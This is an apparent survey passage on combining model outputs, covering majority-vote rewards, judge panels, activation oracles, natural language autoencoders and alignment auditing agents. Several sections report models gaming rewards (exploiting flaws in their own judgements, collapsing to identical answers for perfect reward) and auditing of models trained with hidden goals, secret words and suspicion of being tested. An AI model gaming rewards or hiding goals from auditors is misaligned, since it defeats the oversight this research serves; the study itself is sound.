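Checking every claim in every answer takes a lot of work, and many checks would not affect which answer a system chooses. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) selects one answer from a pool by checking only claims that could change the choice. It lists the claims in all the answers and records whether each answer asserts a claim, denies it or does neither. One check can then support some answers and count against others.

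Each answer starts with a score, s, based on how often it appears in the pool. Each type of check has a discrimination index, κ, which measures how well its results separate correct answers from incorrect ones. An index of 0.5 means the check is useless. After a check, the method adds log(κ/(1 − κ)) to log(s/(1 − s)) for each answer the result supports, and subtracts it for each answer the result contradicts.

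Suppose answer A, with a score of 0.6, says that an image is a CT scan, and answer B, with a score of 0.5, denies it. The available check has an index of 0.7. If the check confirms the claim, A rises to 0.78 and B falls to 0.30. If it refutes the claim, A falls to 0.39 and B rises to 0.70. When both results are equally likely, the top score after the check averages 0.74, an improvement of 0.14. If both answers had said that the image was a CT scan, their scores would have risen or fallen together and the top score would have averaged 0.58, below the original 0.6, so the check would not have been worth making. The method makes the check with the highest ratio of expected improvement to cost, and repeats until it runs out of budget or no remaining check is worthwhile.

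In theory, checking individual claims can take far fewer checks than checking whole answers. If 64 answers cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six error-free checks of single claims identify the correct answer. Checking whole answers one at a time would take 60 checks to have more than a 95% chance of finding it.

The gains on medical images were much smaller. Qwen3-VL-30B, a vision-language model, wrote 16 answers to each question, and a larger model from the same family did the checks. All the selection methods used the same answers and check results, so the comparison is closely matched.

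| Question set | Gain over majority vote, in points | 95% interval | At least one of 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 0.26 | −0.47 to 0.99 | 82.1% |
| PathVQA | 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.81 | 61.5% |
| PMC-VQA | 0.58 | 0.19 to 0.97 | 65.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 0.40 | −0.15 to 0.95 | 64.7% |

Choosing which claims to check also made little difference. The method clearly beat random checks only on VQA-Med, and that comparison was uneven because the method could use some types of check that the random one could not.

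On MedXpertQA-MM, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 of 2,000 questions. For 706 of these, none of the 16 answers was correct, so no selection method could have helped. The other 627 had at least one correct answer among the 16, but a gain of 0.40 points amounts to only eight questions.

The main obstacle was probably the poor quality of the checks. When the larger model judged single claims from the image, its discrimination index was between 0.50 and 0.54 on all four question sets, so its judgments contained almost no information about which answers were correct. Judging a whole answer worked better, with an index of 0.61 to 0.72, but used twice as much of the budget. The results may even be slightly optimistic, because the researchers estimated the indices from the same questions used for the test.

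### How images differ from text

An image caption can always be checked against the image, while checking a biography written from memory requires finding a source first. How much the image helps depends on whether the checking model can interpret it. Models could often catch their own mistakes about potted plants, but checks of single claims about medical scans were little better than guessing.

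Models can repeat errors when describing images as well as when writing about facts, but for different reasons. The legend about Einstein is a false belief that a model can learn from many texts. When a model mentions sky above a patch of grass, it is relying on a reasonable expectation that is wrong for that photo. Different models may well share such expectations because they learn from similar photos, but the caption experiments do not establish how often this happens. A direct test would count how many captions in each pool mention each absent object. The cat mentioned in three of ten captions is a single example, so it is weak evidence of the usual rate.

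It is also unclear whether consensus filtering works better on text than on images. Ghosh and colleagues' method removed many false claims from biographies, while Zhou and colleagues' text-only method gave mixed results on image descriptions. But Ghosh and colleagues applied explicit thresholds to several answers from the same model, while Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to find what different models' answers had in common. The two studies also scored different kinds of claim.

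The role of the aggregator differs more clearly. A language model that combines biographies may have learned that Einstein was good at mathematics, and can therefore reject the legend even if most of the answers repeat it. But it can't use general knowledge to determine whether there was a cat in a particular bathroom. To measure how much seeing the image helps, researchers could give one vision-language model the same captions and instructions twice, once with the image and once without it. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues made this comparison.

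## Combined labels, critiques and rewards as training data

If a caption for an image of a bathroom mentions a cat that isn't there, it misleads only the people who read it. But a model trained on that caption may learn to invent cats when it describes other bathrooms.

Agreement makes this risk harder to notice. Developers who lack correct answers often keep only the training examples on which most samples or judges agree. Repeated errors pass this filter and then look like some of the most reliable data in the set.

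### Using the majority answer as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule rewards some attempts, and the training software makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The rule usually relies on an answer key. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the key with a vote. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The software then gives 32 of the answers a reward of 1 if they match the label and 0 if they don't, and updates the model. The updated model writes the answers for later votes, so the labels can change during training.

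Zuo and colleagues trained models on benchmark questions without showing them the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. After training, the model's single answers on MATH-500 were more accurate than a vote over 64 of its answers had been before. But the votes used as rewards may not explain all of the gains, since Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

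Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used votes to make preference labels instead. Their model writes eight solutions to each problem. A solution with the most common answer is labeled preferred, and one with the least common answer is labeled rejected. If the leading answer has fewer than half the votes, the method discards the problem. Each remaining pair gets a weight equal to the difference in votes divided by eight, so a pair whose answers got six votes and one vote has a weight of 5/8. Training makes the preferred solution more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers ran this process twice, with a stricter threshold the second time because the model had become more consistent.

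The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of a vote over eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 51.8% |
| One round with vote labels | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Two rounds with vote labels | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| Two rounds with correct answers | 64.3% | 72.6% |

Training on vote labels worked almost as well as training on correct answers. The second round made single answers more accurate but not the majority vote, which suggests the model was mostly learning to match its own majority answers. On the harder MATH problems, two rounds raised accuracy by only 5.3 points, from 14.5%.

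### Why wrong labels can do little harm

At the start of TTRL's training on AIME 2024, the majority answer, which served as the label, was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This is because a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong.

Suppose the correct answer is 7. Of ten sampled answers, three are 12, one is 7, and the other six are six different wrong numbers. The label is 12, so the three 12s wrongly get a reward of 1 and the 7 wrongly gets a 0. The other six correctly get a 0, so 60% of the rewards are right. If eight answers are 12 and two are 7, every reward is wrong.

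Reward accuracy overstates the quality of the training signal, though, because even in the first case, every answer that training makes more likely is wrong. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training method also gives the most weight to the weakest majorities. It rescales the rewards for each question, giving each rewarded answer a weight of √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of answers that receive a reward. An answer backed by 20% of the samples gets a weight of 2, while one backed by 80% gets 0.5.

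Training can still succeed despite wrong labels because each update combines many questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly when many of them push the model in the same direction.

To test this, they started with correct rewards and reversed some of them, either at random or by a rule based on length. The rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. They then compared the resulting update with the one from correct rewards. A score of 1 means that both point in the same direction, and a negative score means that training pushes the model away from the correct update. (Scores slightly above 1 are sampling error.)

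| Share of rewards reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority-vote rewards scored 1.00 on the same answers, and four other models' results were also within error of 1. In these tests, mistaken votes on different problems had little in common.

The distinction between scattered and repeated errors therefore applies to a whole training set as well as to one pool of answers. One wrong date for a battle probably does little damage, but a model that habitually supplies a plausible date when it doesn't know the real one could affect thousands of labels in the same way. Wilson and colleagues expect vote labels to fail on widely shared misconceptions, but they tested only mathematics.

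Training with correct labels still produced a better model than training with vote labels. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote labels and to 84.5% with correct labels.

### When training ends in agreement on a wrong answer

An ordinary vote leaves the model unchanged, but using the vote as a training reward makes the winning answer more common and the next vote more one-sided. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous version. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80% after one update and 97% after three. Real training steps produce only part of this change, but in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to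 Truth* (2025) also proves that the probability of the most common answer approaches 100%, whether or not it is correct.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on 17,398 competition problems. At first, its accuracy on other contests rose about as fast as when the rewards came from an answer key. Accuracy peaked at roughly twice its original level after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with the answer key kept improving slowly.

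When the model collapsed, its reward rose suddenly as its accuracy fell, because its answers to the same problem matched more often than ever. KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs had moved from the original model's, jumped at the same time. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned a perfect reward because identical answers always win the vote.

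A model can also reach this state while its reasoning still looks sound. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model trained on majority votes that reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its final answer.

Different settings changed when the collapse came but rarely prevented it. He et al. tried five rewards based on a model's agreement or confidence, and all raised accuracy before lowering it. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that every model tested, except one specialised in mathematics, failed under prolonged training.

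In He and colleagues' tests, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. This may be why TTRL works on a contest with only 30 questions. The researchers also trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. Its accuracy on other problems still improved, but it gave wrong answers to the training problems more and more consistently. Benchmark scores can therefore rise even as training reinforces some of a model's errors.

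### Ways to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found three measures that helped. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, and a set 1% the size of the training set was enough. Another was to train on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without an answer key by the size of the majority among the model's answers.

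The third approach was to take all labels from the original model, so that they could not drift during training. This made training more stable without lowering peak accuracy much. But it also preserves any errors the original model repeats across its answers, and Wilson and colleagues found that these labels produced much less of the correct update than fresh votes did.

Newer methods are designed to identify unreliable votes. Yan and colleagues reward the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and uncertain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method averaged 49.3% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for TTRL. Most of this gain came from one benchmark on which TTRL had broken down during training. On the other four, their method averaged 51.2% and TTRL 48.4%.

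In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make training more cautious on questions with close votes. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. They acknowledge that it cannot detect when a clear majority is wrong.

*Co-rewarding* rephrases each question, which can expose answers that depend on the wording. This method typically worked better than ordinary vote rewards, even when training with those rewards also included the rephrased questions.

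A verifier can provide information that the votes lack. He et al. tested one on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only arithmetic, which is easier than checking most claims in a biography. The model judged its own solutions, and around step 200 it began to exploit mistakes in these judgements. The judgements then became more accurate again, and the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles.

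### Rewarding the claims in a long answer

Long answers need a different kind of label because their final answers can't be counted. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, adapted Atomic Self-Consistency, the sentence-clustering method, to produce preference labels. Their method, ACPO, clusters the sentences from 30 answers to each question. An answer gains a point for each sentence in a cluster of two or more and loses a point for each sentence that stands alone. Training then favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

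The researchers compared ACPO with FactAlign, which uses labels checked against Wikipedia.

| Model and test | Precision before | Precision with FactAlign | Precision with ACPO | Claims before | Claims with ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 79.8% | 83.3% | 82.1% | 121 | 144 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 55.9% | 57.1% | 58.0% | 61 | 68 |
| Phi-3 Mini, LongFact | 78.0% | 81.2% | 84.6% | 90 | 71 |
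| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 41.7% | 47.1% | 51.8% | 88 | 67 |

ACPO, which uses no outside source, had higher precision than FactAlign in three of the four tests. But its effect on the number of false claims depended on the model. Judging by the table, false claims per answer on LongFact fell from about 20 to 11 for Phi-3 but rose from about 24 to 26 for Llama. Llama's precision still improved because it added many more true claims than false ones.

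The scoring rule may explain why Llama wrote more. Applied claim by claim to the five Einstein answers, it gives Answers 1 and 2 a score of 3 and the others a score of 2. Answers 1 and 2 each gain a point for the false claim that Einstein failed mathematics. Answer 3 is the only one without errors, but it contains only two claims, so it ties for the lowest score. Training could therefore favour Answer 1 or 2 over Answer 3.

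*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests another way to make training data from a model's own answers. The model writes ten answers per prompt, a second model splits each answer into claims, and a filter removes claims that seem false. A third model merges the remaining claims into a new text. The paper tests two filters. One checks claims against Wikipedia, and the other is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The table shows how Mistral 7B wrote biographies after training on each kind of text, with the number of claims per training text held equal.

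| Training text | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own answers, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, Wikipedia filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own answers, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

About half of the total gain came from training on short texts that had not been filtered for truth, which taught the model to write less and refuse more. The internal filter accounted for the other half. It worked best even though its output was less accurate than Wikipedia or the other filter's output. Earlier research suggests this may be because training on true but unfamiliar facts can teach a model to state things it doesn't know. In Khairi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments with fused answers, too, more accurate training data did not bring an equal gain in the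 trained model.

The merging step introduced some errors. If every step had preserved the facts, the rebuilt biographies would have been 100% factual, but they scored between 92.7% and 94.4%. The researchers inspected 20 errors and found that merging caused 5 of them. If those 20 are typical, merging made 1% to 2% of all claims false. That is a small share of one biography, but a training set can contain thousands of biographies.

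### Merging critiques

A critique can do harm by missing a real fault or by inventing one. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI studied both problems in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. But it also reported some bugs that did not exist.

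CriticGPT sampled many critiques and selected one using a score that combined predicted quality with the number of problems the critique raised. When the score gave more weight to the number of problems, the selected critiques caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

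Merging several critiques could help more than selecting one. Suppose a program has two bugs, and each of five critiques has a 50% chance of including each bug. Each critique also contains one invented problem that appears in none of the others. A single critique then contains on average one real bug and one invented problem, while all five combined contain an average of 1.9 real bugs and five invented problems. Keeping only the problems that appear in at least two critiques leaves an average of 1.6 real bugs and no invented problems.

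If several critics wrongly believe that a safe function is dangerous, the invented bug stays in the merged critique, and training on that critique would teach the model to remove safe code. A developer can often check a reported bug by running a test, but there is usually no such test for a critique of a historical essay or a safety argument.

### Panels of judges

Developers also combine preference labels by asking several models which of two answers is better. Using different models should prevent a judge from favouring its own writing, but judges can also favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a similarity score called CAPA:

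κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option. Chance agreement is the same probability for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would, by chance, both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%. If they agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, unlike a simple comparison of which questions the two models get wrong.

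Nine judges then marked answers from other models as right or wrong without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often also more accurate, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

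Adding judges helps less than it seems to if the judges share such preferences. Kohli estimated that a panel of nine models was equivalent to only about two independent votes. Shared preferences can affect a unanimous label even more.

Suppose that five judges compare pairs of answers, and each judge is right 80% of the time. On 35% of the pairs, all five react to the same cue, such as length, and cast the same vote, which is right 80% of the time. On the other pairs, they vote independently. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.35, about what Kohli measured. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 pairs.

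| | One judge | Five independent judges | Five judges with a shared cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous labels | – | 3,280 | 5,632 |
| Wrong labels among them | – | 3 | 702 |
| Odds that a label is right (unanimous for panels) | 4 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

When the correlated panel is unanimous, its label is right 88% of the time, compared with 80% for one judge and 99.9% for five independent judges who all agree. Its unanimous label provides about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. The panel is also unanimous more often than independent judges would be, so a developer who looked only at agreement would think the correlated panel was better.

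Keeping only the unanimous labels lowers the error rate from 20% to 12%, but about 700 of the 702 remaining errors come from the shared cue. If that cue is length, those 700 or so labels all train the model to prefer the longer answer when the shorter one is better. Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that such errors do far more damage than the same number of random ones. To detect the problem, the developer would need to check a sample of the unanimous labels without relying on the panel, which has already agreed on all of them.

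Differences between models are also useful when one model's labels train another. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models and found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two were less alike. They also found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, which would make a varied panel harder to assemble.

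## Combined explanations and audit reports about a model

People who check an AI system increasingly rely on text that another model wrote about it. This text may describe the system's internal state or report on an investigation of its behaviour. A false claim in it can lead a developer to miss a real problem or try to fix one that doesn't exist.

### Turning activations into words

A language model represents each token it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. These can hold information that never appears in the model's output, but people cannot read them directly.

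An activation oracle is a second language model that has learned to answer questions about the activations of a first one, the target model. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how the oracle receives its input. Software records the target's activations at the last ten tokens of a prompt. The oracle's own prompt contains ten placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder, the software replaces the oracle's activation r with

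r + s‖r‖ · h/‖h‖,

where h is the target's activation, ‖h‖ is its length and s is usually 1. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's activation, but never the target's text.

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two modified copies of the target model, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both copies first learn from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be thinking about at a certain point in a text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser with −‖h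 − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, so descriptions that allow a closer match receive a higher reward.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended its own line with "rabbit". But the description also quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

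### How many claims lack support

Such inventions are common. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model split each description into claims and checked them against the text the target model had read. The judge also tried to answer questions about the text from the description alone, such as what its topic was and which of ten continuations was real.

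| Target model | Claims without support | Questions about the text answered correctly | Real continuation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The descriptions were useful even though most of their claims were unsupported. For example, one text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart. Its description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but gave three different invented names.

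Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about its details. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were supported, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details.

A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model's internal state. The first line of the couplet never mentions a rabbit, but the model seems to have been planning the word. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This defence applies only to claims about the model's internal state, so the claim that the prompt contained the words about a white jacket is still false.

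### What the reward does not check

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an autoencoder's description can identify an activation even if the description is false. Similarly, many readers would recognize Einstein from "the physicist who failed mathematics at school", although he didn't fail. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the description is true.

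False claims can even help the reconstructor. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned, but the name still indicated the right subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false but related claims, then unrelated ones. The results for individual texts were too noisy to use the reconstructor as a reliable check on single claims.

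The reward can also fail to increase when a description adds true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point in any of four directions, say north, south, east or west. A description that correctly narrows the options to east or west rules out half of them, but the average of east and west is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no closer than before. In general, the smallest possible average error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Here it is 2 with or without the extra information, so the verbaliser gets no extra reward for providing it.

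Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. With that copy, ruling out north and south helps the reconstructor. On three models, 61% to 73% of claims were unsupported with this method, compared with 78% to 84% with the standard one, and the descriptions were about equally useful. Most claims were still unsupported because the new reward doesn't check them against the text either.

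An experiment cited by Lek and colleagues shows that reconstruction depends little on truth. The experimenters trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B from Claude's usual guesses and another from guesses Claude had deliberately made false.

| Starting text | Variation in activations explained | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual guesses | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
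| False guesses | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible, by which the experimenters meant not true of the text. This may be because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made everything else up, and a few true details may be enough for a good reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on descriptions of the last token explained 67% of the variation.

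### Agreement between an oracle's answers

If single descriptions are this unreliable, an obvious remedy is to collect several and trust what they agree on. The clearest evidence for this comes from activation oracles.

Torrielli and colleagues used target models that each had a secret word. A model could give hints about its word but had learned never to write it, so an oracle could find the word only in the activations. The researchers asked each of four oracles 6,000 questions, covering 20 secret words. For each question, they sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 1 and measured confidence as the share that gave the most common answer. They also asked the oracle to state its confidence as a number. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

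| Oracle | One answer correct | Most common of 20 correct | Calibration error, agreement | Calibration error, stated confidence | Correct when choosing from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 40.2% | 5.7 points | 58.2 points | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 22.5% | 14.7 points | 75.3 points | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 21.9% | 17.7 points | 78.3 points | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 42.9% | 13.4 points | 56.2 points | 55.0% |

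Agreement among sampled answers gave the most reliable confidence estimates for free-text answers. Other measures did better on some oracles, but each had a larger error on its worst oracle than agreement did on its own worst. But voting did not make the answers more accurate.

In nearly all its wrong answers, the oracle named none of the twenty possible words and instead wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often repeating a word from its question. When Torrielli and colleagues had the oracle choose from a list of the twenty words, it was right much more often. Even when none of its twenty samples contained the secret word, it chose the right word from the list about a quarter of the time. This method requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal does not have.

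How to interpret a given level of agreement also depends on the temperature, because lower temperatures make samples more alike whether or not they are right. For Qwen3.6-27B, the calibration error was 48 points at a temperature of 0.3 and 10 points at 1.75. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature, but the known answers have to come from outside the pool.

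Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, filtered answers by agreement between samples. On a similar secret-word task, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were correct. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left 19.4% of the items. At these rates, the filter would remove about 523 of the 534 wrong answers in every 1,000, along with about 283 of the 466 right ones.

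This method probably works well for secret words, because each answer is a single word that is either right or wrong. But when an oracle is asked why a model changed its mind, it can give an answer so vague that every sample agrees with it. Bauer and colleagues had a related problem when they trained oracles to be more specific, as the oracles at first scored worse for invented details.

### Claims that recur from token to token

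Readers of autoencoder descriptions can check whether the descriptions of neighbouring tokens agree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims from the final description also appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

Recurrence has led to at least one real discovery. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and long before the reply began, the descriptions had repeatedly mentioned Russian but seldom other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

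Part of the link between recurrence and truth may reflect how general a claim is. The claim "This text is about Korean history" fits every token of a passage, while a particular name or date may matter at only one. General claims are also more often true, so recurrence could indicate generality as much as truth. Comparing equally specific claims would show how much evidence of truth recurrence itself adds.

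The ten-token test also covered only claims about the text, which a person could check by reading it. A reader needs recurrence most for claims about what the model is thinking, and the test doesn't show whether it works for those.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a rule closer to union to measure how often a model suspects it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as suspicious if any of the 50 descriptions contained that suspicion. Even rare inventions could add up under this rule. If each description had an independent 1% chance of inventing a suspicion, the rule would flag about 40% of transcripts. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations, compared with 26% of problems from a coding benchmark. The verbaliser therefore seldom invents this particular claim on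 ordinary text. Šekrst and Geld point out that the activations might still represent something other than a belief about a test, such as a prompt that looks artificial.

### One witness questioned many times

Agreement among ten descriptions from one autoencoder is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent sources, because the same verbaliser writes all the descriptions using the same background knowledge. If it associates the Joseon dynasty with a particular king, it may repeatedly name him when describing a text about the dynasty that never mentions him. This would be a repeated error, like the legend about Einstein's mathematics.

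A model's activation at each token draws on the text before it. Two adjacent tokens have almost the same text before them, so a misleading phrase that affects one activation will probably affect the next. Sampling several explanations of the same activation only shows how consistently the verbaliser interprets it.

Repetition can be much weaker evidence when the descriptions are not independent. Suppose that 24% of claims about details are true, and that a neighbouring description repeats a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. One repetition then triples the odds that the claim is true, raising its probability from 24% to 49%. Nine independent repetitions would raise it to over 99.9%. But if the other eight descriptions always repeat whatever the first neighbour repeats, they add no evidence, and the probability stays at 49%.

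Another reason for caution is that a description may identify the subject of an activation but not the details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this by using the reconstructor to turn competing descriptions into activations and checking which came closer to the original. The verbaliser's own description was treated as true. It beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent copies with one false claim edited in only 60.2% of the time (sample size 35, standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

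The test was easier in one way, because the reconstructor's choices were scored against the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But it may also have been harder than it sounds, because the verbaliser's description could already contain false claims, so some comparisons may have been between a partly false account and one with an additional error. Denamganaï also tested only one autoencoder, and only claims that could be checked against the conversation itself.

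Methods that can fail in different ways give better evidence. Changing an activation and watching the output, as in the rabbit example, tests a claim without running the verbaliser again, and so does searching the training data. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and looking for independent support before fully trusting a finding.

Bauer and colleagues suggest building training questions for oracles from topics on which many autoencoder descriptions of one activation agree. That would remove many errors that appear in only a few descriptions, but the oracle would still be trained on any error the autoencoder repeated, as with majority labels in reinforcement learning.

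### Combining many investigations

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described an agent that investigates a model by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. When tested on a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, the agent found the goal in 13% of single investigations. It often kept pursuing an early idea, so Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

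A majority rule could not have achieved this. If five independent investigations each have a 13% chance of finding the goal, at least three will find it only 1.8% of the time, while at least one of four will find it 43% of the time. The combining agent therefore had to recognise or develop a finding that most of the investigations had missed.

A combining agent that accepts minority findings can also accept false ones. The 13% and 42% figures measure how often the audit found the hidden goal, not how many false findings its reports contained. The main protection against false findings came from checks on the model itself. In one example, an investigator used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model.

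Anthropic had people check the findings of another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. The agent found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted, but it also produced many transcripts of possible problems. Union is reasonable here if reviewers have time to read everything the agent collects.

The 42% may be somewhat optimistic, because Anthropic used the same hidden-goal test to develop the agent and to evaluate it. Planted goals may also be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident. In a later version of the test with a different auditing model, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The agents could compare the autoencoder's descriptions with the audited model's behaviour. For instance, they could ask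 it for a recipe and see whether it included chocolate, since adding chocolate to recipes was one of its planted habits.

### Taking the majority of many explanations

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues for combining explanations by majority. These explain predictions made from tables of data, such as which customers will leave a bank, rather than activations. Several runs of a language model each produce an explanation, such as "a high balance raises the risk for new customers". Other agents then apply consensus filtering, which keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

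Li argues that a claim found in many independent, accurate explanations probably reflects a real pattern in the data, while one that depends on a particular prompt will appear in only a few. A prediction agent also tests whether each explanation is useful by applying it to customers whose outcomes are known, and another agent revises the explanation in response to the errors. Activation descriptions have no equivalent test, so the case for a majority rule is stronger for Li's explanations.

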